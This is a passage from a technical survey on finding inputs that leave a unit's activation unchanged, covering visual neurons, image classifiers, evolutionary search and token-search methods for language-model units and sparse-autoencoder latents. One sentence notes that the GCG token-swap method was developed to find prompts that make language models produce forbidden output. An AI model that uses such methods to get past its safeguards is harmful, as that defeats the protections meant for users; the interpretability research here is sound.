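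On such a map, a contour consists of closed loops and lines that end at the map's edge. For each of 90 maps, Wang and Ponce recorded the lowest level at which the contour was still a single loop. This level tended to be lower in later visual areas, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex more often had one isolated peak, while contours for neurons in the primary visual cortex tended to break up at higher firing rates. Units in ResNet-50 showed a similar trend from early to late layers, with a correlation of −0.59.

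A map like this can't show whether the full level set is connected. A flat cut through a doughnut can give two separate circles, even though the doughnut's surface is in one piece.

One neuron in the inferotemporal cortex had an easily described contour. The search for its preferred image led to a round, reddish-pink object. Along the contour at 80% of the maximum response, the object kept roughly the same shape while its colour went through the hue circle. The neuron also responded strongly to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast, though less than to the best synthetic image. The photographs are useful support because they didn't come from the generator.

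Any smooth, isolated peak on a two-dimensional map has closed contours around it, so the loop itself is expected. Unusually, the images along this one differ in a property we can name, hue. The neuron isn't fully invariant to hue, because every image on the contour produces 20% less firing than the image at the peak.

Wang and Ponce found that most level sets had no such easy description. They attribute this to a neuron responding to several features at once, so that more of one can make up for less of another. In the three-input unit, the effects of raising x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 2 likewise cancel out, and no everyday word describes that combined change. A researcher who tests only changes with names, such as rotation or a shift in colour, may therefore miss most of the changes that leave a unit's activation the same.

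### Training a network to produce the family

Baroni and colleagues took the second approach. They trained a small network that takes the position of a pixel and outputs its shade of grey, so running it on every position produces an image. The network also takes a latent variable θ, and changing θ changes the whole image. Training adjusts the network until every value of θ gives an image that strongly excites the neuron.

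For a circular family, the network receives cos θ and sin θ instead of θ. The images for θ = 0 and θ = 2π are then identical, so the family forms a closed loop without a jump.

Without a further condition, the network could produce the same image for every θ. A contrastive term prevents this. For each θ, it compares the image with those from nearby values and those from distant values:

log [average of exp(s/τ) over nearby values ÷ average of exp(s/τ) over distant values].

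Here s is the cosine similarity between two images, which is 1 for identical patterns and −1 for opposites. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. If all the images are the same, the ratio is 1 and the term is zero. The term grows when neighbouring images resemble each other and distant ones don't, which favours images that change gradually as θ increases. The full objective is the sum of this term and the neuron's normalised activation, which is its activation divided by its activation on the most exciting input.

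Each training step shifts a grid of evenly spaced θ values by a random amount, so that training also covers the values in between. The method fixes the brightness and contrast of every image.

Baroni and colleagues first tested this on simulated neurons with known invariances. For a complex cell, θ came to represent the position of the stripes, and the network covered the whole cycle almost perfectly. It did equally well for a neuron that responds to stripes in any direction. For a neuron that tolerates changes in both position and direction, a network with two latent variables could put position on one axis and direction on the other.

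The results were worse when the latent variable had the wrong shape. With a line instead of a circle, the network covered only half of the complex cell's cycle, because the contrastive term pushes the images at the two ends of the line apart and stripes differ most when they are half a cycle apart. When the latent variable was circular but the neuron tolerated only a limited range of directions, the network either went through the range twice or made a sudden jump. A half-covered cycle or a jump can therefore come from the researcher's choice of latent variable.

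### Matching one neuron's family to another

Two complex cells may respond to different parts of the visual field, or to stripes of different widths and directions, so the images that activate them differ even if both cells are insensitive in the same way to the stripes' exact position. *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons while disregarding these differences.

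They first train an image-producing network with a circular latent variable for one neuron, then freeze it. Next, they search for an affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) that makes the whole family of images excite a second neuron as much as possible. They tabulate the second neuron's average response on a scale where 0 is its response to a grey image and 1 is its response to its own most exciting input.

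The table is not symmetric. Suppose an idealised simple cell's activation is max(0, cos φ) for stripes at phase φ. Its one best image fully excites a complex cell, giving an entry of 1. The complex cell's images cover every phase, so the reverse entry is the simple cell's average activation over them, which is 1/π, or about 0.32. A high entry in one direction and a low one in the other therefore suggest that one neuron's family of images contains the other's.

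Bashiri and colleagues group neurons whose rows in the table are similar. They tested this on 36 simulated neurons of six types: two types of simple cell, complex cells and three types with invented invariances. The six neurons of each type differed in position, size, direction and shear. The method sorted all 36 neurons correctly.

They then used a model of neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques. Its predictions correlated at 0.73 with the recorded responses, averaged over repeated showings. They chose the 100 of 458 neurons that the model predicted best. Since recordings are noisy and a real neuron's tolerance is probably never exact, they accepted a family once its average activation reached 90% of the maximum and no image was below 85%. For the simulated neurons, the limits had been 99% and 98%.

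The 100 neurons formed five groups, and the two large ones were simple and complex cells. Neurons in the three smaller groups responded to more complicated patterns, such as a checkerboard-like texture that could change locally. This is a further reason to doubt Cadena and colleagues' conclusion that simple and complex cells cover all the major invariances in monkeys. Unlike the result in mice, it can't be explained by a difference between species.

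It is still moderate evidence. Every group included neurons from both animals. When Bashiri and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random starting values, the agreement between groupings was 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. But they chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, so the count of five isn't very reliable.

Bashiri and colleagues also trained a second model of the same neurons. On average, the images made with the first model excited a neuron in the second 89% as strongly as images made with the second model itself. This rules out some quirks of a single network as the explanation. But both models learned from the same recordings, and the second kept most of the first one's design, so they could share errors. Nobody has shown these images to the monkeys. Bashiri and colleagues say that such experiments are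 needed and that they can't fully exclude recording artefacts as the source of the groups.

### Choosing the number of dimensions in advance

The level set of a unit that receives thousands of pixels normally has thousands of dimensions. A one-dimensional circle is consistent with this only because these methods search near the maximum.

If images have a fixed norm and measure 93 by 93 pixels, the size used in the macaque model, the ideal complex cell reaches its maximum only for its preferred stripes. The images of these stripes form a circle. At 90% of the maximum, an image can combine stripes in any position, with 95% of the norm, and any pattern that the cell ignores, with 32% of the norm. (The squares of the two parts add up to 1.) These images form a surface of 8,647 dimensions. A network with one latent variable could trace a loop on that surface, but only one of infinitely many.

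Even near the maximum, the researcher has to decide how many latent variables to use. Bashiri and colleagues used one per neuron, which they think is enough for the primary visual cortex, but they say other areas may need more. When Baroni and colleagues gave the network one latent variable for a neuron that tolerated changes in both position and direction, the network found a single path through the two-dimensional family. The path depended on the random starting values and the temperature. At a high temperature, only the position of the stripes changed, so someone looking at the images would have concluded that the neuron requires one direction.

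Adding latent variables doesn't fully solve this. For a simulated simple cell, the network ignored both latent variables, which is correct because that cell has only one best image. But for a neuron that did tolerate changes in direction, the network ignored one of the two at a temperature of 10 and used both at 0.3. An unused latent variable is therefore weak evidence that no further invariance exists, unless the result holds at several temperatures and with different starting values.

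Training also takes much more computation with extra latent variables. With 20 values per variable, each training step needs 20 images for one latent variable, 400 for two and 8,000 for three.

Tausani and colleagues studied one output unit of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They searched an image generator's 4,096-number codes for matching images and estimated the dimension of the results afterwards, rather than fixing it in advance. The dimension estimated from distances between neighbouring images was about a tenth of the number of straight directions needed to describe the same images. A strongly curved family would produce this gap, just as a circle has one dimension but needs two straight directions. The estimate describes only the images their search found. The search pushed those images as far from the reference image as it could, so the estimate may not hold for matching images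 closer in.

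## Searching when gradients are not available

A researcher needs the network's weights to compute a gradient. A company may keep the weights private while letting outsiders send images to a model and read its outputs. Nobody can measure the strength of every connection leading to a living neuron, so an experimenter can only show images and count spikes, the electrical pulses the neuron fires.

Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, calls this black-box search. The only information available is the function's values at the points tried, and the effort of a search is measured by the number of those points. That number is tightly limited for neurons. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, report that one search is usually limited to 1,000 to 3,000 images, which take 20 to 40 minutes to show.

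Estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time would use up that budget at once. With an image generator whose codes have 4,096 numbers, a single step takes 4,097 images, one for the current code and one for each small change. Noise means that each image would also have to be repeated. If spikes arrive at random, an image that produces 20 on average will often produce 16 or 24. To measure a rise from 20 to 21 with a standard error of half a spike, the experimenter would have to show each of the two images about 160 times.

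Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested a method that estimates gradients from small differences, using units in image classifiers as stand-ins for neurons. It beat a genetic algorithm (which recombines and randomly alters the best codes so far) in the later layers when there was no noise, but with realistic noise it did worse in every layer tested and often found no good image.

### One generation of an evolutionary search

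An evolutionary search tries a whole batch of codes, keeps what the better ones have in common and repeats. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, is a widely used example. Each round, or generation, has four steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a few dozen codes, zₖ = m + σyₖ. Here m is the centre of the search, σ is the step size, and yₖ is a random vector whose covariance matrix C determines whether the codes spread further in some directions than in others.
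2. The image generator turns each code into an image.
3. The researcher shows the images to the network or the animal and records one activation for each.
4. The algorithm ranks the codes. The new m is a weighted average of roughly the best half, with more weight on the better ones. C stretches along the directions in which the best codes lay. σ grows if recent moves of the centre point the same way and shrinks if they cancel out.

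We rank the codes by activation f when maximising a unit, and by the gap |f − c| when matching a target c. The search depends only on the order of the codes, so the squared gap would give the same search.

A gradient search for an activation of 3 in the three-input unit, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1), never left the origin because the gradient there is zero. If we instead draw inputs around the origin with a step size of 1, about a third of them turn the unit on, which gives the search a way to move. Suppose the first four are (1, −1, 0), (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). Their activations are 2, 0.5, 0 and 0. Averaging the two inputs whose activations are closest to 3 moves the centre to (1, −0.5, −0.5), where the activation is 1.25.

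The centre's x₃ has fallen because one of the two best inputs happened to have a low x₃. Later generations would tend to correct this, since raising x₃ would raise the activation. Nothing corrects such chance changes in directions that have no effect on the activation.

### What works in 4,096 dimensions

Wang and Ponce compared 12 gradient-free methods on units in two image classifiers, with 3,000 images per search. On average, CMA-ES reached 70% of the highest activation that any method found for the unit, and random sampling reached 14%. They then compared a faster version of CMA-ES with a genetic algorithm on neurons in two monkeys. In the 12 experiments where at least one method raised the firing rate, CMA-ES ended 44% higher than the genetic algorithm.

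Adapting the covariance matrix, which gives the method its name, contributed almost nothing. The learning rate for the matrix is proportional to 1/d² for a code of d numbers, and here d is 4,096, so d² is about 17 million. After 75 generations of the faster version, the variance in the widest direction was less than 0.02% larger than in the narrowest.

Wang and Ponce attribute the success mainly to shrinking steps. With their generator, the length of a code mostly sets the image's contrast, and its direction sets the pattern. Codes get longer during the search, so a step of the same size changes the pattern less. They built a version that fixes the length, never updates the matrix and shrinks the angle between codes on a schedule. It beat the faster CMA-ES by about 7% overall but had no clear advantage once they added noise.

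They also found that the path of a search looks much like a random walk. Many directions in the code barely change the image, so the ranking gives no guidance along them and the code drifts. Two searches can therefore end at distant codes that produce nearly the same image, so the distance between codes is a poor measure of how much the image can change without changing the unit's activation.

Repeating the search gives some variety in the images. When Xiao and Kreiman used ten random starts per unit, the final activations typically varied by less than 10%, while the images differed in their pixels. But these searches all maximised the activation and did not select for differences between the images.

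### Stretch-and-Squeeze

Tausani and colleagues added that push in a method they call Stretch-and-Squeeze. It starts from a reference image x*, usually the unit's most exciting input, and has two objectives:

- Stretch: make ‖r(x) − r(x*)‖ as large as possible, where r(x) is either the image's pixels or its activations in a chosen layer.
- Squeeze: make |f(x) − f(x*)| as small as possible, where f is the unit's activation.

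Tausani and colleagues use Pareto ranking to compare images on the two objectives. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The images that no other image beats form the first front. Removing them and repeating the comparison gives the second front, and so on. Within a front, images with a smaller gap in activation rank higher. A weighted sum of the objectives would need a weight, like the λ of a diversity term, and the result would depend on it.

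Here is an invented example with a reference activation of 30:

| Image | Distance from reference | Gap in activation | Front | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | First | 1 |
| B | 200 | 5 | First | 2 |
| C | 150 | 6 | Second | 4 |
| D | 300 | 25 | First | 3 |

B beats C because it is both further away and a better match. D is the furthest away, so nothing beats it, and it ranks above C even though its activation is only 5 or 55. Pareto ranking doesn't require choosing a weight, but it also sets no tolerance for mismatched activations.

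CMA-ES then updates its distribution from the top 30% of the ranking. Each generation has 50 images and a run lasts up to 500 generations, so one run can use 25,000 images. That many took about two minutes on a workstation with one graphics card.

The main test used 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, with ten runs per unit from different random starts. With the stretch applied to pixels, the images ended at an average distance of 271 from the reference. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the largest possible distance between two images of this size is 388. Changing all 150,528 values by about 0.7 would give a distance of 271.

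Tausani and colleagues also rotated, shifted and rescaled the reference images. None of these changes moved an image as far in pixels as the search did, and the most extreme ones lowered the activation much more. The comparison favours the search because it optimises both of the quantities compared. Still, the result supports the earlier point that testing only named changes misses much of what a unit tolerates.

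The direction of the change matters a great deal. A search with the objectives reversed, looking for small changes to the image that alter the activation as much as possible, pushed the activation below zero at a distance of only 72, so the unit isn't simply insensitive to pixel changes in general.

Both objectives were necessary. With squeeze alone, the activation came close to the reference's, but the images stayed about as far from the reference as the random starting images were. With stretch alone, the images moved away from the reference, but the activation stayed near its low starting value.

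### How invariant the images are

The images from the main test are the loosely matched ones mentioned at the start, whose activation averaged 34% below the reference. A looser match allows larger distances for any unit. For the idealised unit 10 − x₁² − x₂², a 10% drop in activation allows inputs up to 1 from the peak, and a 34% drop allows inputs up to 1.84 from it. The distance of 271 therefore applies to a loss of about a third of the activation, and a stricter tolerance would presumably give a smaller distance.

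Part of the drop comes from the early-stopping rule, which ends a run once 90% of its current images activate the unit at least as strongly as the best of about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. A most exciting input can activate the unit far more strongly than that photograph. For the CaffeNet unit described earlier, the best photograph reached only 56% of a synthetic image's activation, so the rule would let a search stop 44% below the reference. In the main test, 63% of runs used all 500 generations without meeting the rule, and their images averaged 85% of the best photograph's activation.

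Even so, most of the images activated their unit as strongly as the top 0.1% of photographs do. "Invariant" here means that the unit still responds strongly compared with its responses to natural images, which is a weaker claim than that its activation stays the same. The stronger claim could still hold among the images themselves if several of the ten runs for a unit end near the same activation, even though none matches the reference.

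Using a peak as the reference also makes matching hard, since almost any change lowers the activation. When Tausani and colleagues used strongly activating photographs as references for 12 of the output units, they report that the new images moved far from the photographs while preserving the activation. Such photographs are probably better references for finding inputs that match in the strict sense.

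### Choosing where to push the images apart

The kind of image found depends on which layer is stretched. For the adversarially trained network, stretching the pixels mainly changed luminance and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the pose or viewpoint, or added more copies of the object. These labels are rough (stretching the pixels also changed the object's size), but the three sets of images do differ. A simple classifier identified the stretched layer from the pixels more than 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For a normally trained ResNet-50, it was almost always right.

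We should expect this from the distance measure. The easiest way to get a large pixel distance is to turn bright areas dark and dark areas bright. A late layer responds less to such changes, so a search that measures distance there has to find other changes.

Each run pushes its image away from the reference but not from the results of other runs, so different runs can produce similar images. If a pixel is white in the reference, for example, black is the furthest value in every run. The ten images for a unit varied least when the stretch applied to pixels. In the adversarially trained network, stretching pixels gave images that differed about as much as two photographs of the same category, while stretching the middle layer gave images that differed about 1.7 times as much. Each difference was measured in the layer being stretched.

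In an experiment on neurons, a population of recorded cells would have to serve as the stretched layer, and electrodes reach only a small part of any brain area. Tausani and colleagues imitated this limit by measuring distance with only 1,000 or 100 randomly chosen units from a layer. In the middle layer, which has 200,704 units, 100 is about 0.05% of the total. The images showed similar kinds of change to those found with the full layer.

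They also applied the method to 50 hidden units in each of two layers, with the stretch on pixels. In the adversarially trained network, 88% of runs for the middle layer and 89% for the late layer met the stopping rule, compared with 67% and 27% in the normally trained one. In the example units they show, one region kept the same feature in every image while the surroundings changed, which made it easier to see what the unit detects than in a set of most exciting inputs. This is a judgement from looking at a few units, but the pattern does resemble the bipartite invariance of neurons in mice.

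### Can people recognise the images?

If a network ignores the same changes to an image that people ignore, people should still recognise the object after those changes. Tausani and colleagues tested this with photographs from 12 categories, such as goldfish, grand piano and cup. For each photograph, they searched for other images that preserved the activation of its category's output unit. They ran the search on a normally trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, applying the stretch to pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.

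Twenty-five people recruited online each saw 540 images, including unaltered photographs and most exciting inputs. Each image appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a brief blank and a burst of pixel noise. The person then picked one of the 12 categories.

People recognised the adversarially trained network's most exciting inputs about as well as the photographs, and much better than the normally trained network's. These inputs alone suggest that adversarial training brings the network close to human vision, but the results for the matching images were more mixed. The adversarially trained network's matching images were more recognisable overall, but became less recognisable as the stretch moved from pixels to the middle layer and then to the late layer. For the normally trained network, images from the late layer were the most recognisable, with no clear difference between the other two.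 The gap between the networks therefore narrowed with depth.

One reason for the decline in the adversarially trained network may be that a late layer represents much of what identifies an object, so pushing images apart there removes features that people rely on. The rise in the normally trained network may be partly due to better matches. In the earlier runs from most exciting inputs, 87% of that network's pixel searches failed to meet the stopping rule, compared with 6% of its late-layer searches, and the searches from photographs may have behaved similarly. Match quality can't explain the decline in the adversarially trained network, because its late-layer searches also met the rule more often than its pixel searches.

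Six other network architectures also classified the images, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The adversarially trained networks followed the human pattern closely, but only some of the normally trained ones did. Images made for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 gave similar trends.

The decline with depth depends on the kind of adversarial training. These networks had learned to resist changes of limited total size. When a ResNet-50 was instead trained to resist limited changes to each pixel value, the images stayed equally recognisable or became more so with depth, at least to other networks trained that way. In vision transformers, the observer networks recognised images from the middle and late layers about equally well, and better than those from pixels.

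### Compared with gradient search

Evolutionary search needs far more evaluations than gradient-based search. The band method described earlier produced 500 images in about 500 gradient steps, while one Stretch-and-Squeeze run can use 25,000 images to produce a single result. That number hardly matters for a network on a graphics card, but showing that many images to a neuron would take more than five hours at the fastest rate Wang and Ponce give, not counting the search for the reference image. Tausani and colleagues have not yet tried the method on living neurons, and would first need to make it work with far fewer images.

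Noise affects both the search and the final check. When Wang and Ponce added noise with a standard deviation of half the response, the activation reached by the faster CMA-ES fell from 70% to 33% of the best known value for output units, and from 84% to 57% for units in an early layer. With that much noise, a single recording can hit the target by chance. To measure an image's average response to within 10%, an experimenter would need to show it about 25 times.

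The match is loose because the search also pursues distance without setting a tolerance for the gap in activation. The lack of a gradient doesn't by itself make the match loose, since squeeze alone brought the activation close to the reference. A simple remedy would be to rank the images within a tolerance first, ordered by distance, and then the rest by their gap in activation. In the invented example, a tolerance of 5 would give the order B, A, C, D.

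Evolutionary search also depends more heavily on the image generator. A gradient search can change 150,528 pixel values directly. A covariance matrix for that many values would have about 23 billion entries, and even an evolutionary search without one would get very little guidance from a few thousand images. Searching over the generator's short input code is feasible but limits which images can be found. Tausani and colleagues chose their generator over more realistic ones because photographic detail may be irrelevant to units in early layers. A closely related generator learned to reconstruct images from a classifier's activations, and *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* notes that it can also make images that resemble no particular object. The choice of generator can determine whether a search works at all. For neurons in the primary visual cortex, Wang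 and Ponce raised the firing rate in all ten searches with a texture-like generator and in none of ten with a generator of realistic objects.

For neurons, the main alternative is the gradient search described earlier, run on a fitted network. It allows unlimited noiseless evaluations, but the real neurons may not respond to its images as predicted. Xiao and Kreiman suggest combining the two approaches. For matching inputs, one could find varied candidates with the fitted network, then use the limited recording time to correct those that miss the target.

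## Finding different texts that give a language-model unit the same activation

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token to an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through its layers. Most of the image searches changed the input in small steps, but a token can only be replaced with a different token, which makes the activation jump.

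Mistral-7B, an open language model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token texts to search. But, as with the inputs of 1s and −1s described earlier, a search can't move continuously along a level set from one matching text to the next.

### Ties, tolerance and position

With unlimited precision, two different texts would almost never give a unit exactly the same pre-activation. But computers round the pre-activation, and a 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values. Mistral's vocabulary allows about a billion two-token texts, so on average more than 15,000 of them share each value. Which texts share a value depends on the number format, so text searches also need a tolerance, scaled to the unit's usual variation as before.

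The exact ties that a ReLU produces at zero are especially common for the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers train this second network to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a large set of learned directions. Training keeps most latents at zero on any given token, so a useful target activation has to be positive.

A unit has a separate activation at every token. In most current language models, that activation depends only on the token and the ones before it. If a unit's activation is 3 at "bank" in "She walked to the bank", it stays 3 whatever text follows. The architecture makes this true of every unit, so we can't learn anything about a particular unit from it.

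The researcher has to decide which activation to match. Adding words that activate the unit less leaves the text's highest activation unchanged but lowers the average. Matching the activation at the last token avoids both problems, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measures activations there.

### One unit compared with the whole hidden state

The hidden state is the full list of numbers that a layer produces at one token. Two different texts with the same hidden state at the last token would be metamers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that such pairs almost never exist.

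Nikolaou and colleagues' proof treats the squared distance between two texts' last-token states as a function of the model's weights. Because the model is built from real-analytic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two texts the same state, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps.

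The theorem assumes smooth nonlinearities, so it doesn't cover ReLU. It also doesn't rule out collisions built by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.620 apart, far above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. They also took the ten texts whose states were closest to another text's and added each token in the vocabulary to them, one at a time. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision.

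Coarsely rounding hidden states can make different texts produce the same state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no such collisions among the sampled texts with 16-bit or 8-bit states, but found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after rounding the states to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits instead of the states and found no collisions.

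As with images, matching a single unit's activation is far easier than matching the whole hidden state. If 1% of 100,000 texts give the unit an activation within the tolerance, those 1,000 texts form about 500,000 matching pairs, but probably no two of them have the same hidden state.

If the target is a whole hidden state, there may be no text that produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves this for states that researchers produce by steering, which means altering the model's activations directly. The problem is much less likely when the target is a single unit's activation taken from real text.

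### Filtering a corpus

The simplest method is to run many texts through the model, record the unit's activation at every token, and keep the texts where it falls within the tolerance around the target. Researchers more often keep the texts with the highest activations, which changes only the last step.

One pass over a corpus can collect examples for thousands of units, but it takes a lot of compute to study just one. Studying rare latents also requires a very large corpus. If a latent is active on 0.001% of tokens, a million tokens will activate it only about ten times, at different levels.

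The results also depend heavily on the corpus, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and mostly described historical events, and those from a set of novels described people taking things out of pockets or briefcases.

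The neurons they examined had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four datasets. Differences in how strongly the datasets activated a neuron explain only part of this. When they compared the top ten sentences from two datasets, the ranges of activations overlapped in 38% of cases. So sentences with quite different themes often gave a neuron similar activations, and any one dataset would have shown only some of the neuron's patterns.

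Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to BERT giving sentences on similar topics similar hidden states. The top sentences from one dataset can therefore share a topic simply because their hidden states are close together. The four datasets also occupy different regions of the space of hidden states. Human judgement adds to the problem, since both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the randomly chosen sets of sentences. They saw one in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions in the hidden state.

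For about 2% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, though, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more often than chance would produce. The lesson for matching is to apply the same activation band to several very different corpora and keep texts from each.

### Relaxed tokens

A gradient search needs an input that can change in small steps. We can write each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the usual embedding. A relaxed token spreads its weight over several entries, for example 0.7 on "cat" and 0.3 on "dog", and the search can adjust these weights gradually.

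The search then has to return to real tokens. The Gumbel-softmax trick does this by replacing the current probability qᵥ of each token v with

pᵥ ∝ exp((log qᵥ + gᵥ)/τ).

Here gᵥ is random noise and τ is a temperature that the search slowly lowers. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at τ = 1 but become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. At the end, the search picks the most probable token at each position.

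In 2018, Poerner, Roth and Schütze, in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, used this trick to maximise units in a small model trained on image captions. On average, the resulting five-word texts activated the units more strongly than the best five-word texts from a corpus. For a unit associated with the word "race", the best corpus text was about horse racing and activated it at 9.45. The search found a mixture of horse and motorcycle words that reached 13.32, so the corpus had shown only part of what activates the unit.

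To match a target activation, we can replace the activation in the objective with its squared difference from the target, and minimize that. But a relaxed text, which blends tokens, may match the target when no nearby real text does. Suppose one token gives an activation of 8, another gives 2, and an equal blend gives 5. A search for 5 can stop at the blend, and lowering the temperature then turns the blend into one of the two tokens, which moves the activation to 8 or 2. The final check therefore has to use real tokens, and the search should continue if their activation doesn't match the target.

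Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, show how much optimised inputs can differ from real words when they aren't required to match one. They optimised inputs to maximise the activations of 924 BERT neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best single word. For 99.7% of neurons, the word closest to the optimised input was not the one that activated the neuron most.

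Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single words reveal very little of what a neuron encodes. However, the model never receives such blends in normal use, so the earlier disagreement about inputs unlike the training data applies here too. The earlier problem with setting targets from a synthetic maximum is also worse here, because half the relaxed maximum is about 21, far above what single words usually reach.

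### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, keeps real tokens throughout. Researchers developed it to find prompts that make language models produce forbidden output, and later applied it to hidden units. Each round has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient for every entry in the token lists. This gives an estimate of how each possible swap would change the activation.
2. Keep the most promising tokens at each position.
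3. Make a few dozen candidate texts, each with one random swap from those tokens.
4. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the best one.

GCG normally maximises, so aiming for a target activation requires changes to steps 2 and 4. Step 4 can keep the candidate whose activation is closest to the target. For step 2, suppose the activation is 4.5, the target is 5, and two swaps have estimated effects of +0.6 and +6. The gradient of the squared gap favours the +6 swap, because it gives the direction of the needed change but not its size. Ranking swaps by how close their predicted activation is to the target favours the +0.6 swap, which would give 5.1.

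The gradient estimates are rough because swapping a token is a large change. When Cardoso and colleagues tested them on 50 latents, the swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly over the sampled gradient ranks, but the best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing candidates, but the model must be run to check whether a candidate gives the same activation.

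GCG's texts are usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended it into evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), which maximises

f(t) − λH(t).

Here f(t) is the unit's activation on text t, and H(t) is the average cross-entropy, which is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. EPO keeps eight texts, each with its own value of λ. In every round it makes 32 altered copies of each text and selects the best one for each λ. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one text, which helps when the search gets stuck.

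They ran EPO 60 times on one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so a search for a target may need several starts here too. Three of the texts they list have activations within 0.2 of 7.5, although the searches weren't aiming for that value:

| How the text ends | Activation |
|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 |
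| "(* ejemplo" | 7.64 |

The texts otherwise differ, and "ejemplo" is Spanish for "example". The neuron's activation rose above 5 almost only for phrases like these, but many other kinds of text activated it below 5. Searching for texts with an activation of 7.5 would make the neuron look like a detector of examples, while a target of 3 would probably make it look polysemantic.

We could use EPO to match a target activation c by replacing f(t) with −|f(t) − c|. It would also help to rank texts within the tolerance above all others and order them by fluency, as suggested for Stretch-and-Squeeze. An ordinary maximising run also produces matches. Thompson and colleagues measured 76,800 candidates in each 300-round run, and saving those within the tolerance would take almost no extra work. Many would differ by only a token or two, so getting real variety would take several runs.

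### Writing texts for sparse-autoencoder latents

Recent work applies these searches to latents, which tend to have clearer meanings than neurons. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. They added a step to EPO that keeps the tokens with the highest activations, plus some random ones, and has a second language model fill in the rest. Among reasonably fluent texts, this version beat the strongest corpus examples on 96.9% of latents and standard EPO on 60%.

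Some of the new texts corrected earlier impressions of a latent. The corpus examples for one latent mostly mentioned recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading automatic description and responded mostly to the number "1".

The filling-in step could easily be adapted to find matching texts. Starting from one matching text, we could keep the tokens that matter most, have the second model rewrite the rest many times, and save every version whose activation is within the tolerance. This would show which parts of the text can change without losing the match. It would miss matches that use entirely different key tokens, so we'd need several starting texts.

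ADAPT, a method by Cardoso and colleagues, builds its starting texts by adding likely tokens and keeping the best results. It then alternates between gradient-guided token swaps and swaps to tokens the language model gives high probability. On 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, EPO for 78.6%, and BEAST, which searches without gradients, for 84.0%. A run took about 80 seconds on one graphics card.

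In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents, whereas Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat GCG on 92.4%. The results probably differ mainly because Graham and colleagues counted only texts within a set range of cross-entropy, which excluded most of GCG's. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in scoring and took the best of six separate GCG searches. So EPO is the better choice if the texts need to be fluent, but GCG is reasonable otherwise.

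Making texts more fluent may not make them show a latent's pattern more clearly. Three people rated how clearly the texts for 60 latents showed each latent's known pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings of its texts, but texts with higher activations were generally clearer. This is less encouraging for targets well below the maximum. Cardoso and colleagues note that latents, whose directions overlap, can interfere with one another, especially at low activations. A text might therefore match a low target through the combined effect of other features.

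These methods also do little to keep the texts different. ADAPT divides its texts into three groups that don't compete with each other, which prevents one good text from displacing all the others, but it has only three groups and nothing makes them differ. A diversity term could make them differ, but counting differing tokens would be a poor measure of distance, because adding one word at the start shifts every later token, so two nearly identical texts can differ at almost every position. Comparing hidden states would be better, as the image searches did with activations.

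### Training a decoder to write matching texts

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, train a network to write matching texts. They start with an activation vector z from one place in a model, such as the hidden state at a token, and define its preimage with a tolerance:

{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

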